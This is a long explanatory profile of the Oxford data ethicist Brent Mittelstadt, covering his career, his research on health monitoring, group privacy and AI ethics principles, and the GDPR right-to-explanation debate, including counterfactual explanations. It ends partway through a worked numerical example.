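# Brent Mittelstadt: a career from medical ethics to data ethics at Oxford

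## Training, university posts and advisory roles

Brent Mittelstadt is a philosopher and Professor of Data Ethics and Policy at the Oxford Internet Institute, a University of Oxford department that studies how digital technology affects society. Data ethics examines the moral problems that arise when people and organisations collect, analyse and act on data, including through AI. Much of his work concerns machine learning, in which a program derives rules from examples. For instance, a bank might supply records of past borrowers, including who repaid, and the program fits a formula that scores new applicants. The formula isn't written by hand, and in a large system it is hard to read. The law he has written about most is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a European Union law that has applied since 2018 and gives people rights over the data that others hold about them.

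### Early training

In an interview for the University of Oxford's *Applying philosophy to AI*, Mittelstadt said he chose philosophy early for its big questions about truth, knowledge and the good life. He then wanted to know how the answers relate to everyday life. That led him to ethics, particularly medical ethics, which "in turn naturally lent itself to technology".

His first documented research was *Transforming the Brute*, a thesis he wrote at the Centre for Applied Ethics of Linköping University in Sweden. In it, Mittelstadt (2009) asked whether it is ethically acceptable to create animals that feel no pain for use in biomedical experiments. Scientists, academics and companies had discussed the possibility for some decades, including genetically engineering animals without a functioning cerebrum. The catalogue entry gives no degree, but the thesis was presumably for a master's, since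 he wrote his doctoral thesis four years later. His profiles at De Montfort, Oxford and the Weizenbaum Institute list no first degree.

Mittelstadt then took his doctorate at De Montfort University in Leicester. His thesis, *On the Ethical Implications of Personal Health Monitoring* (Mittelstadt, 2013), examined what happens to medicine as a moral practice when devices and sensors monitor patients outside hospitals and clinics. The university's Centre for Computing and Social Responsibility funded the research, which had links to the EU projects PHM-Ethics, on health monitoring, and ETICA, on the ethics of emerging information technologies.

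Mittelstadt holds a doctorate in applied ethics on a medical subject, from a centre for computing ethics. The repository record lists *On the Ethical Implications of Personal Health Monitoring* simply as a PhD thesis, with keywords including "applied ethics", "bioethics", "medical ethics" and "computer ethics". *Brent Mittelstadt*, a contributor profile at The Conversation, lists a PhD in Applied Ethics dated 2014, which fits a thesis of 2013 if the university conferred the degree some months later. He did not train as a medical doctor, and bioethics was only part of his subject. An earlier biography at The Conversation, from his doctoral years, puts computer ethics first in his background, ahead of applied ethics and bioethics. His later move from medicine to data was therefore a smaller change than it looks, since he had been studying medical technology among computing scholars from the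 start.

He stayed at the centre as a research fellow. His De Montfort University staff page from then, *Dr Brent Mittelstadt*, places him in the School of Computer Science and Informatics and lists teaching in computer ethics, ICT management and security management. His main interests were medical information technology and data mining, and he was still interested in animal ethics. His thesis had drawn on the philosophers Alasdair MacIntyre, for the ethics of virtue, and Jürgen Habermas, for an ethics based on the conditions of fair public argument, and he hoped to develop their ideas further. The page also gives the first sign of a link to Oxford, an affiliation with the university's Department of Computer Science, without a date or job title.

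### Oxford and the Alan Turing Institute

The only full set of dates for his Oxford posts comes from AI Speakers Agency's *Brent Mittelstadt*, a commercial booking page. According to the page, he came to Oxford in 2014 as a postdoctoral research fellow, with a junior research fellowship at St Cross College, and became a research associate in 2017, a senior research fellow in 2019, associate professor and Director of Research at the Oxford Internet Institute in 2022, and full professor in 2024. The order of the posts is more reliable than the exact years, because the page puts his doctorate in 2010, three years before the thesis, and the institute still called him "Research Fellow" in a press release of December 2019.

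His first senior collaborator at Oxford was Luciano Floridi, an Italian philosopher known for the philosophy of information, which treats information as a basic concept for ethics and the theory of knowledge. Floridi held a chair at the Oxford Internet Institute, from September 2013 according to the database LittleSis, and left in 2023 to direct Yale University's new Digital Ethics Center. The two worked together on the ethics of biomedical Big Data, very large, linked collections of health-related data in which analysts look for patterns that no single record shows. Convoco's *Dr Brent Mittelstadt*, a speaker's biography from these years, credits him with organising workshops and symposia on the subject, funded by the Brocher Foundation and Oxford's John Fell Fund. These events led to a special issue of the journal *Philosophy & Technology* and a book, *The Ethics of Biomedical Big Data*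 (2016), which he and Floridi edited. Mittelstadt then drew up ethical guidelines for designers of internet-connected health devices as part of a project called DASH.

Two fellowships then allowed him to work beyond medicine. He held the first, a postdoctoral fellowship from the British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, at the Oxford Internet Institute. There he studied whether an ethical audit of a decision-making algorithm was possible and what standards it would need. The other was at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, where he was first a research fellow and then a Turing Fellow. The Oxford Internet Institute's profile of a colleague, *Helen Margetts*, describes the Turing as a partnership between the UK government and thirteen universities, including Oxford. Mittelstadt's 2017 review of the literature on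 connected health devices appears to carry a Turing e-mail address, so his connection with the institute probably dates from that year or earlier. In *Showing articles associated with Brent Mittelstadt*, an undated University of Oxford profile from his fellowship years, he called himself "a data ethicist" and no longer listed medicine among his interests, which were algorithmic accountability, fairness, transparency and data protection law.

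Medicine remained part of Mittelstadt's work, and his staff profile at the Oxford Internet Institute lists several large projects that involve it. He led a team on ROADMAP, which dealt with the ethics and governance of a Europe-wide data platform for Alzheimer's research. He has also led Trustworthiness Auditing for AI, a three-year project with the University of Reading to find out which tools for checking explanations, bias and fairness are useful in practice. Its two test cases are healthcare and open science. Another project develops machine learning for the early detection of inflammatory arthritis. Outside medicine, he led work on privacy and trust for PETRAS, a national research centre on the security of connected devices.

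Mittelstadt's funding has come mostly from charities and public funders. Over a five-year period, he disclosed support from the Wellcome Trust, the Sloan Foundation, the Department of Health and Social Care (through the AI Lab of NHSX, then the health service's digital unit), the British Academy, the John Fell Fund, the Alan Turing Institute, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, the Miami Foundation and Luminate Group.

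His awards are for joint work. In 2018 and 2021 he received O2RB Excellence in Impact Awards, which recognise impact outside academia, for research on explaining AI decisions and on bias and discrimination law. In 2019 a paper he wrote with Sandra Wachter on inferences drawn from personal data won a prize at the Privacy Law Scholars Conference. His Oxford profile lists this as the best paper award, but the publication list at his Berlin post lists it as the Junior Scholars Award.

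### Wachter, Russell and the GET programme

Mittelstadt wrote most of his best-known research with two co-authors. One is Sandra Wachter, a legal scholar who works on data protection, discrimination law and the regulation of AI. Since March 2025 she has headed the department of Technology and Regulation at the Hasso Plattner Institute and the University of Potsdam, and she holds a professorship at the Oxford Internet Institute, according to the Hasso Plattner Institute's *Two new professors for the HPI*. Her German chair is a Humboldt Professorship worth 3.5 million euros. According to the Alexander von Humboldt Foundation's *Alexander von Humboldt Professorship for Artificial Intelligence 2025*, it is meant to build up ethical and legal expertise on AI in German business and society.

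Chris Russell is a computer scientist who specialises in machine learning. He too is a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, and he contributes to the joint papers a working knowledge of how machine-learning systems compute their results, which a philosopher and a lawyer lack.

The three coordinate the Governance of Emerging Technologies (GET) research programme, which the Oxford Internet Institute's *New research to explore governance of emerging technologies* (2019) announced on 16 December. The Miami Foundation, the Alan Turing Institute, the British Academy, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Luminate funded it. Mittelstadt said that the programme brought together work already under way at the institute, and its first four projects support his account: one on explaining "black-box" decisions, two on a right to reasonable inferences, and one on auditing automated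 decisions. Several of the collaboration's best-known papers had appeared before GET gave it an institutional framework and a common budget.

The Oxford Internet Institute's *Programme on the Governance of Emerging Technologies* asks, in order, what the law requires, what is ethically desirable and what is technically feasible. Mittelstadt explained in the Oxford interview that a team begins with the existing law, then asks whether compliance is enough or developers ought to go further. Someone then has to change the technology to meet the legal and ethical expectations. Many of the group's papers reflect this order, opening with a close reading of a statute and ending with a formula or procedure that an engineer could use.

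It is less clear how long the programme ran, or whether it is still running. At its launch, it was due to last until 2022. The institute later listed its dates as January 2019 to December 2024, which puts the official start eleven months before the announcement. In the summer of 2026, the institute was still introducing Mittelstadt as GET's "founder/coordinator". Most likely, the original grants have ended and the group continues under the same name.

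### Posts in 2026

Mittelstadt is a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, but it is unclear whether he is still its Director of Research, an internal post that senior academics hold for a time. Helen Margetts, a political scientist, held it from 2004 to 2009. The institute's full profile of him still listed the title in March 2026, as did the University of Oxford's *Professor Brent Mittelstadt* in June. The short staff entry in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Professor Brent Mittelstadt*, also from June, lists only the professorship. An older version of that entry, on the page for the Oxford Internet Institute's *BBC Radio Oxford 8 June 2022* (2022), listed "Director of Research" first.

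The newest official listing, on the Oxford Internet Institute's page *The New Era of Lawyerless Contracting* (2026), dates from late July 2026 and also gives Mittelstadt the shorter title. It lists a colleague, Bernie Hogan, as Director of Graduate Studies, so the omission of an administrative office for Mittelstadt is probably deliberate. When the Oxford Internet Institute (2025) named a new director and deputy director from January 2026, it explained that leadership roles there typically last three years, so a term that began in 2022 would have ended in 2025. The speakers' agency already calls him a former Director of Research. He has most likely left that post, though the institute's announcement did not mention it and two Oxford pages still contradict this conclusion.

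He also has a position at the Weizenbaum Institute, a Berlin research centre for the study of digital society. The institute's *Prof. Brent Mittelstadt* lists him as co-principal investigator of a research group on norm-setting and decision-making, and as leader of an affiliated project called "Ethics and Governance of Innovation". The group's work is close to what he has done at Oxford for a decade. According to the institute's *Norm Setting and Decision Processes*, the group examines established procedures for making decisions about other people, from court cases and arbitration to content moderation and algorithmic systems, and asks how to judge them.

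Principal investigators at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin are mainly responsible for research groups and advise the managing board on scientific strategy. The January 2026 version of the institute's *Principal Investigators* did not include Mittelstadt, and the group's own list of members doesn't either. The speakers' agency dates the appointment to 2025, so the lists may be out of date, or they may leave out co-investigators. His Berlin profile gives the Oxford Internet Institute as his organisation, which suggests that he holds the post alongside the Oxford chair.

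### Advisory roles

Mittelstadt has advised quite a few public bodies, but for most of them the record doesn't show what he told them. There are two clear exceptions. In 2022 he wrote a report for the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation of 46 states, on how AI affects the relationship between doctor and patient. In 2025 he wrote a guide for Equinet, the network of Europe's national equality bodies, on using the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act in investigations of bias and discrimination.

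In Britain he sat on the National Statistician's Data Ethics Advisory Committee, which considers whether proposed uses of data for research and official statistics are ethical. He has also advised the Department for Culture, Media and Sport; the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates drugs and medical devices; and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which the government set up in 2018 to advise it on data and AI. The Weizenbaum Institute describes his work with all three in the past tense, along with his work with the Council of Europe, Equinet, Britain's national standards body and the Responsible AI Institute, a non-profit organisation.

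His main professional appointment is with the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), whose members handle data protection for companies and governments. He joined the advisory board of its AI Governance Center in January 2023, and IAPP's *Brent Mittelstadt, AIGP* lists his term as 2023 to 2026. His only recorded activity there is a talk at the association's 2023 conference on AI governance, about what civil society and academia were missing. He also serves on the editorial boards of the journals *Big Data & Society* and the *Journal of AI Law and Regulation*.

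On his Oxford profile, Mittelstadt discloses that he has advised Fable Data, Mind Foundry and GSK Consumer Healthcare. He describes the advice as part of his science communication and policy outreach, and gives no dates, duties or fees. Mind Foundry is an AI company that grew out of Oxford research, and GSK Consumer Healthcare sold over-the-counter medicines before it became Haleon in 2022. Readers might want to know more about his advice to Fable Data, because the company sells anonymised records of consumer spending and he co-leads a project on what advertisers and financial firms should be allowed to infer from data about their customers.

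## Health monitoring, patient data and the limits of ethical principles

Mittelstadt's earliest work in data ethics was about personal health monitoring, the subject of his doctoral thesis. A simple example is a wristband that logs blood pressure all day and can send the record to a doctor. A more elaborate system uses sensors around a flat to track how an elderly tenant sleeps and moves, and alerts a relative if she falls. Hospitals had reason to be interested, since a patient who can safely stay at home frees a bed.

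### The argument of the thesis

In *On the Ethical Implications of Personal Health Monitoring*, Mittelstadt treated medicine as a "practice", MacIntyre's term for a shared activity with "internal goods" that people can obtain only by doing the activity well. In MacIntyre's example, a child who plays chess for sweets could get sweets in other ways, but can gain the particular skill and imagination of a good chess player only by playing. Virtues are the character traits people need to obtain such goods. In medicine, the doctor's fee is like the sweets, while understanding a frightened patient and treating her with compassion are internal goods.

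Mittelstadt drew on Habermas to explain how such a practice could decline. Habermas divides social life into a "lifeworld" of values, habits and meanings that people share and keep up by talking to one another, and a "system" of institutions that run on money, power and rules. Within the system, people use conversation to get results. A doctor with ten minutes per patient, for example, steers the talk towards the facts needed for a diagnosis. Habermas speaks of the "colonisation of the lifeworld" when institutional ways of working spread into areas of life that used to depend on mutual understanding.

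The argument starts from the claim that good medicine depends on virtues, many of which doctors exercise face to face. Remote monitoring removes some of these meetings. It also favours what sensors can measure and what saves an institution money, and these standards may clash with what patients and doctors regard as good care. Medicine could therefore change in a way that makes virtuous doctoring harder, even if nobody intended it. The weakest step is from fewer meetings to worse doctoring, because a nurse who no longer has to take routine readings might have more time to talk. Mittelstadt claimed only that monitoring *may* inhibit good practice, so the argument doesn't establish how large the risk is.

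He then interviewed potential users in England to test how much the theory could explain and where it needed extending. They could describe their hopes and fears, but not the effects of a technology that was still to come. This raised the question of how far their moral judgements could count as evidence. Mittelstadt answered it with Habermas's discourse ethics, which holds that a moral norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in free and open argument. On this approach, a moral claim about the future can be more or less credible now, depending on the reasons behind it. He based a procedure for assessing such claims on Habermas's concept of translation, which presumably means restating one person's conviction in terms that others can examine.

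Mittelstadt, Stahl and Fairweather (2015), in *How to Shape a Better Future*, raised the same problem for foresight studies and technology assessment in general. They complained that researchers in these fields collect conflicting moral claims without explaining how much weight each deserves. The procedure is a reasonable way to separate better arguments from worse ones, but it can't establish whether doctors become less attentive when their patients go home with sensors. Someone would have to study the same clinics before and after the sensors were introduced to find that out.

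### The review of 68 articles

Alongside the thesis, Mittelstadt and three colleagues at De Montfort reviewed other academics' work in *The Ethical Implications of Personal Health Monitoring* (Mittelstadt, Fairweather and colleagues, 2014). They found 341 articles and kept the 68 that explicitly discussed ethics. Fifty-two of these were about older people. The team sorted the concerns into eight themes, and most articles raised more than one.

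| Theme | Articles | Typical concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 39 | Who sees the data; whether people can be alone at home |
| Autonomy | 31 | Making one's own decisions; coming to depend on the device |
| Obtrusiveness and visibility | 23 | Feeling watched, or forgetting that the monitor is there |
| Social isolation | 21 | Fewer visits from carers |
| Stigma and identity | 17 | Looking frail to others and to oneself |
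| Safety and technological need | 13 | Misdiagnosis from data without context; who decides that someone needs monitoring |
| Medicalisation | 11 | A home that constantly reminds people of illness |
| Delivery of care | 9 | Too much data for doctors and nurses; surveillance of staff |

The counts measure how often academics raised a concern, not how serious it is. Privacy came first even though the team had left it out of the search terms, having reviewed it separately. Delivery of care, the theme closest to the thesis, came last. The literature therefore offered little evidence for or against Mittelstadt's main worry, and he was working on a question that few others had asked.

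*Ethical Issues of Personal Health Monitoring* (Mittelstadt, Fairweather and colleagues, 2011), an earlier version of the review with 39 articles, described a Swedish study in which elderly users felt that a monitor gave them more privacy than a nursing home, where many more people would have seen their data. In another study, carers of people with dementia put safety above freedom for the patients in their own care, but freedom above safety for other people's patients. The carers seem to have been partly protecting their own peace of mind.

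Mittelstadt and colleagues accepted that monitoring can bring hospital routines into the home, but can also get a patient out of hospital and keep her in touch with staff. Their main practical warning was that worry about safety leads people to rely on monitoring, which increases surveillance and so gives carers more power and the patient less. They recommended assessing the risks realistically before anyone installs a device.

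### From devices to data

At Oxford, Mittelstadt turned from the devices to the data they produce. In *The Ethics of Big Data* (2015), Mittelstadt and Floridi reviewed a separate set of 68 articles. Only seven contained empirical research, and only 23 discussed ethics in any depth. The literature concentrated on informed consent, privacy, ownership, the supposed objectivity of data, and the gap between organisations that can analyse huge datasets and the people the data describe.

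The two authors objected to the idea that data "speak for themselves". Doctors write health records to treat patients, without a later researcher in mind. When an analyst merges thousands of these records, much of the context disappears, and the remaining data can look more neutral than they are.

Mittelstadt and Floridi also listed topics they thought others had neglected, including one taken directly from the thesis. As doctors rely more on data about a patient, and less on her body and voice, they may have fewer chances to show understanding and compassion. Mittelstadt and Floridi again used MacIntyre's term "internal goods" for what might be lost. The argument now extended beyond sensors in the home, since a hospital could create the same distance with its own records.

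Mittelstadt returned to devices with a broader review, *Ethics of the health-related internet of things* (2017), which covered 128 sources on internet-connected health devices and divided the problems into those of the device, the data and the practice of care. Consent shows why the division is useful. A resident may agree to sensors in her flat and then forget about them, so he suggested that providers might have to ask again from time to time. Visitors may never have agreed at all. Once a company combines the readings with other records, consent to the device does little to establish what an analyst is permitted to do with the results. In the same year, Mittelstadt published nine principles and nine guidelines for designers.

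### Groups that an algorithm creates

Harm to groups was one of the neglected topics. Researchers often remove names from medical data, and some of them held that this makes consent unnecessary. Mittelstadt and Floridi disagreed, because a finding about a group can affect its members even if no one can identify them. If a study linked an ethnic group to a higher genetic risk of cancer, its members could face discrimination even if they had never taken part.

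An invented example shows how this works with a less familiar kind of group. Suppose a health insurer buys activity data, with names removed, on 10,000 people who agreed to share it. Its software sorts them by whether they wake before 4 a.m., walk less at weekends and own a dog, which gives eight possible groups. In one group of 500 people, yearly claims average £1,200, against £1,000 overall. The insurer decides to charge new customers who fit that pattern £200 more.

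A woman who applies the following month fits the pattern. She wasn't among the 10,000, so nobody asked for her consent to the analysis, and removing the names didn't protect her. She may have agreed to let the insurer use her own answers, but the extra £200 comes from a pattern in other people's data. The original 500 can't do much to help her either. If a member with average claims withdraws, the average stays at £1,200. If a member who claimed £11,200 withdraws, it falls only to about £1,180. The 500 have never met and don't know that they form a group. Discrimination law protects people on grounds such as sex and ethnicity, and it wouldn't normally cover dog owners who wake early unless the pattern closely tracked one of those grounds.

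In 2017 Mittelstadt called these "ad hoc groups" and argued that they should have a right to privacy of their own. He distinguished them from groups that people join, such as trade unions, or are born into. He relied on Floridi's view that information about someone is part of that person's identity. If so, a company that creates new information about a group without consent interferes with the group's identity, even before it makes any harmful decision.

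Mittelstadt argued that a group can hold a right even if its members don't know the group exists and it can't act to claim the right, as long as it has interests that others ought to respect. A company could reasonably presume, for example, that members want to be classified accurately. He considered several versions of the right, from full control over the analysis to a non-binding duty to inform people. The version he thought practicable would let groups oversee the analysis without controlling it. As a legal model, he pointed to the American class action, which joins strangers in one lawsuit, such as people who bought a car with the same faulty safety harness.

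He also admitted that violations would be hard to detect, that a ban on certain kinds of analysis could block useful research, and that one determined member might end up speaking for the whole group. The philosophers Loi and Christen (2019) rejected the central step of the argument. They agreed with Floridi that some groups can have a right to privacy, but argued that Big Data raises a different issue, protection against inferences. They doubted that anyone should have a right to such protection, and found it especially implausible that a group should.

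The insurance example supports Mittelstadt on consent, because no individual's consent covers the harm, but it gives less support to a group right. The applicant pays the extra £200, and a rule about what insurers may infer or charge would help her without anyone having to decide whether early-waking dog owners have a collective identity. His later proposals with Wachter give rights to individuals rather than groups.

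### The case against relying on principles

In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) returned to medical ethics to criticise a trend in AI. He noted that at least 84 initiatives had published statements of values for AI, and that many had settled on principles much like those of medicine. Medical ethicists often reason from respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice, an approach called principlism that the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress made standard. None of the four principles always takes priority, so when a patient refuses a life-saving transfusion, the doctor has to weigh her autonomy against the duty to do her good. An expert group of the European Commission had proposed a similar list for AI: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability.

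Mittelstadt knew the approach well, since "balance of principles" was one of the themes in the 2011 review. He argued that principles influence medicine because many other structures support them, and that AI development lacks these structures.

Unlike medicine, AI development lacks a common aim. Doctors disagree about what health is, but they share the aim of helping the patient, and the law gives them a fiduciary duty to act in the patient's best interests. An AI company has no equivalent of the patient. If it sells a sentencing tool to a court, the tool affects the defendant, but the company's customer is the court and its main fiduciary duty is to its shareholders. Mittelstadt anticipated the objection that hospitals and drug companies also face financial pressure, and replied that strict regulation stops them from putting profit ahead of patients. The reply is fair, but it makes medicine's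 shared aim look less important and its regulation more important. If regulation is the main thing that protects patients, it might do the same for people affected by AI.

AI development also lacks a professional history comparable to medicine's. Medicine revised its norms after serious abuses. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on human beings, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed the Tuskegee syphilis study in the United States. AI developers come from many disciplines and may never see the people their systems harm. The main professional bodies in computing have codes of ethics, but Mittelstadt found them short and theoretical next to the American Medical Association's detailed code.

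Principles are also hard to apply, because a developer has to turn each one into a norm, and the norm into a technical requirement, making a moral choice each time. Two firms could both promise a "fair" system for hospital waiting lists, but one might put the sickest patients first while the other gives more weight to time already spent waiting. Agreeing that the system should be "fair" doesn't justify either design. Medicine has ethics committees, precedents and professional boards to work through such conflicts. Designers have methods for bringing values into their work, but researchers had tried them mostly in universities, where there is less pressure to save time and money.

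The last difference, and the one for which Mittelstadt had his best evidence, is accountability. A negligent doctor can lose the licence to practise, whereas someone expelled from a computing association can go on working in most countries. One experiment found that the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students. A meta-analysis of research on workplace codes found that the mere existence of a code had no discernible effect, and that codes made a difference only where organisations had built them into their culture and actively enforced them.

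Taken literally, the title makes a weak claim, because principles don't guarantee ethical medicine either, as Mittelstadt conceded. His more interesting claim is that the consensus on AI principles was largely about wording, and that disagreements would appear as soon as developers tried to apply the principles. He also feared that companies could improve their reputations and give governments a reason not to regulate just by signing statements of principles.

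He therefore wanted binding accountability structures, with independent audits and documentation of models and datasets. He also wanted researchers to study real commercial systems so that each sector could build its own precedents. He suggested that developers of high-risk AI might need a licence, perhaps starting with those who build facial recognition for the police. He urged critics to examine companies and their business models, not only the conduct of individual programmers, and warned against treating moral disagreement as a design fault that engineers can fix.

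### Critics, and the position in 2026

The philosopher Carissa Véliz drew more hopeful lessons from medicine. *Three things digital ethics can learn from medical ethics* (2019), written a few months before Mittelstadt's paper appeared in November 2019, recommended that the digital world adopt ethical codes, ethics committees and respect for autonomy. Their views are largely compatible, since committees are among the things he said AI lacked. They differ over codes, because his evidence suggests that adopting one achieves little without enforcement.

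Elizabeth Seger, a researcher in AI governance, offered a more direct challenge in *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance* (2022). She accepted that general principles are a poor starting point for detailed design rules, but argued that they are valuable mainly because they influence the field's culture by affecting what developers come to regard as normal and expected. Mittelstadt's own history of medicine partly supports her. The Hippocratic Oath was also a general statement, and medicine developed its detailed norms over centuries. AI is too young to have a long professional history, and shared principles may be one way to start building one. But the research on codes counts against relying on culture alone, and neither side has shown how long it would take to change the culture of AI.

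By 2026 the accountability gap had narrowed the most, at least in Europe. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages, requires companies that supply high-risk systems to manage risks, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. Regulators will be able to fine companies that fail to comply. This is close to Mittelstadt's proposal to hold organisations responsible, though the Act does not license individual developers.

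Methods have also improved somewhat. Since 2023, companies have been able to seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. But auditors check a company's procedures, and a company with good procedures can still build an unfair system. Mittelstadt had made the same criticism of the older design methods.

Professional norms have changed less. IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, now offers a certificate in AI governance, and lists Mittelstadt with the certificate's initials, AIGP, after his name. The certificate may help create a common body of knowledge, but people can build or manage AI systems without it. There has been hardly any progress on common aims and fiduciary duties. A company that meets every requirement of the Act still has no general duty to put the interests of the people its system affects ahead of its own.

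## Explaining automated decisions

In 2016, three years before he criticised AI principles, Mittelstadt helped catalogue the problems they were meant to solve. *The Ethics of Algorithms: Mapping the Debate*, which he wrote with Patrick Allo, Mariarosaria Taddeo, Wachter and Floridi, reviewed the academic literature and sorted its concerns into six kinds. A single loan application can raise all six. Suppose a bank's program turns down a woman who earns £30,000 a year and owes £15,000.

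Three of the concerns are about evidence, such as the records a bank's program uses to refuse a woman a loan. The evidence may be inconclusive, because she may well repay even though people with debts like hers default more often than others. It may be inscrutable, so that neither she nor the loan officer can see how the program got from her records to a refusal. Or it may be misguided, because the bank's records are wrong or leave out people like her.

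Two more concerns are about what the bank does with the evidence. The outcome may be unfair even if the prediction is accurate, for instance if most refusals go to one ethnic group. The program may also have "transformative effects", which change how people understand themselves and each other. Bank staff may come to think of customers as risk scores, and customers may start shopping differently to improve their scores. The remaining concern is traceability. If the refusal was a mistake, it can be hard to tell whether to blame the company that sold the data, the programmer or the manager who relied on the result.

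The 2016 review doesn't rank the problems or solve them. Tsamados, Aggarwal and colleagues later built on it in *The Ethics of Algorithms* (2020). In his next papers after the review, Mittelstadt dealt mainly with inscrutability and asked what kind of explanation the bank owes the woman.

### The dispute over the GDPR

In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued that the GDPR contained no right to an explanation of automated decisions. After the EU approved the law in 2016, researchers, government bodies and journalists had written that it would let people demand an explanation of any such decision.

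They separated two things a bank might explain. One is how its system works in general, such as which data it uses and what the score is for. The other is why the system reached a particular decision, such as how heavily the woman's debts counted against her. Before the bank decides, it can normally explain only the system. The exception is a simple model whose rules the bank fully discloses, since she could then work out the result herself. People were claiming the right to be told, after a decision, why the system had reached it.

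The GDPR mentions such an explanation only in Recital 71, which says that people should be able "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Recitals introduce an EU law and help courts to interpret it, but they aren't binding. Article 22, which is binding, lets people contest the decision, give their point of view and ask for a human to intervene. An earlier draft included a right to explanation, and the three authors thought legislators had left it out of the final text on purpose.

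Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Organisations must give this notice around the time they obtain the data, before any decision, so it can describe only the system. Article 15 lets a person request information at any time, including after a refusal, but it has the same wording as the other two articles, and its phrase "envisaged consequences" suggests something still to come. Mittelstadt and his co-authors concluded that people had only a limited "right to be informed" about how a system works.

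Even if Article 22 did include a right to explanation, it would cover few decisions. The article applies only to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. If a loan officer looked over the program's recommendation and signed it, the bank could argue that the article didn't apply. The authors warned that the GDPR risked being "toothless" and proposed changes to make automated decisions more transparent.

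Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, agreed that no provision of the GDPR is called a "right to explanation", but denied that the right was illusory. They judged whether information was "meaningful" by what it lets a person do. If the woman has a right to contest the refusal, a notice that doesn't help her do so isn't meaningful to her. This is a strong reply because it relies on binding articles and doesn't need the recital. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) disagreed in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, pointing out that the GDPR doesn't explicitly link the information it requires to the right to contest.

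Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale, in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), doubted that a right to explanation would help much even if it existed. The explanations computer scientists knew how to produce might not be the kind lawmakers had in mind or a rejected applicant could use. Edwards and Veale saw more promise in other parts of the GDPR, such as impact assessments and certification, which don't depend on individuals bringing challenges.

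### The law in 2026

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which has the final say on what the GDPR means, has since mostly sided with Selbst and Powles. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), an Austrian operator had refused a customer a mobile phone contract for €10 a month because a credit agency's automated assessment found her insufficiently creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", and the information it sent her suggested that her credit was rather good.

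The Court held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of the result in their own case. It reasoned that people can't properly contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. It also used Recital 71 to interpret the purpose of the binding article. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi were right that a recital creates no rights on its own, but they underestimated how much it could affect the reading of an article. The Advocate General advising the CJEU on the case had cited their paper and both replies.

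The agency doesn't have to hand over its algorithm. In the Court's view, neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be short and clear enough to count as an explanation. It suggested that the agency might tell the customer how far different data about her would have changed the result, which is close to what Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in 2017. A company that claims a trade secret must still show the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see, according to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

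The right still covers only decisions that fall under Article 22, so the 2017 argument about its narrow scope partly stands. But the Court also widened that scope in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that the Court held a credit score to be an automated decision in itself if another company "draws strongly" on it. A loan officer's signature on the final decision is therefore less likely to take the case outside Article 22.

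Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation, even when a decision isn't fully automated. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk AI system, a category that includes many systems for hiring and assessing credit. The decision must significantly affect a person in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

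The date this right takes effect is less clear. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU published the AI Omnibus, a law amending the Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Omnibus kept that general date but, for uses such as hiring and credit, postponed the rules on classifying high-risk systems and the related duties to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so according to the Act's wording it has applied since August. However, a company could argue that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. For now, a rejected applicant can rely more safely on the GDPR.

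### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell wanted organisations to give useful explanations without waiting for courts to settle the law. They proposed counterfactual explanations, which state the smallest change in a person's data that would have changed the decision. In the paper's example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused the loan because her income was £30,000, and that it would have agreed at £45,000. She learns very little about how the program works, but she knows which figure to check for errors and what might help her next application. The three researchers wanted organisations to provide such explanations on request for any automated decision, favourable or not, even if a person had taken part in it.

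Finding a counterfactual is a bit like training the program, with the fixed and changing parts swapped. In training, a computer keeps the records of past borrowers fixed and adjusts the program's internal numbers, or weights, until its predictions fit the records. To find a counterfactual, the computer keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the applicant's data until the prediction changes. Call her real data x, the altered data x′, the program's output for the altered data f(x′), and the desired output y′. The computer looks for the x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

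λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is a penalty for missing the desired output, and the second is the distance between the altered data and the real data. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty, and the computer raises it in steps until the output is close enough to y′. This kind of search can stop at an answer that is better than those near it but not the best overall, so the authors ran it from several random starting points.

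To calculate the distance, the computer divides the size of the change in each item of data by how much that item usually varies between people, then adds up the results. The measure of variation is the median absolute deviation. For incomes, this means finding the middle income, working out how far each person's income is from it, and taking the middle gap.

Suppose the program approves anyone whose income exceeds their debts by at least £25,000, and that the median absolute deviation is £10,000 for incomes and £5,000 for debts. The woman who earns £30,000 and owes £15,000 is £10,000 short, and she could make up the difference in several ways.

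| Change | Distance in the paper | Distance if each part is squared |
|---|---|---|
| Earn £10,000 more | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Owe £10,000 less | 2.0 | 4.0 |
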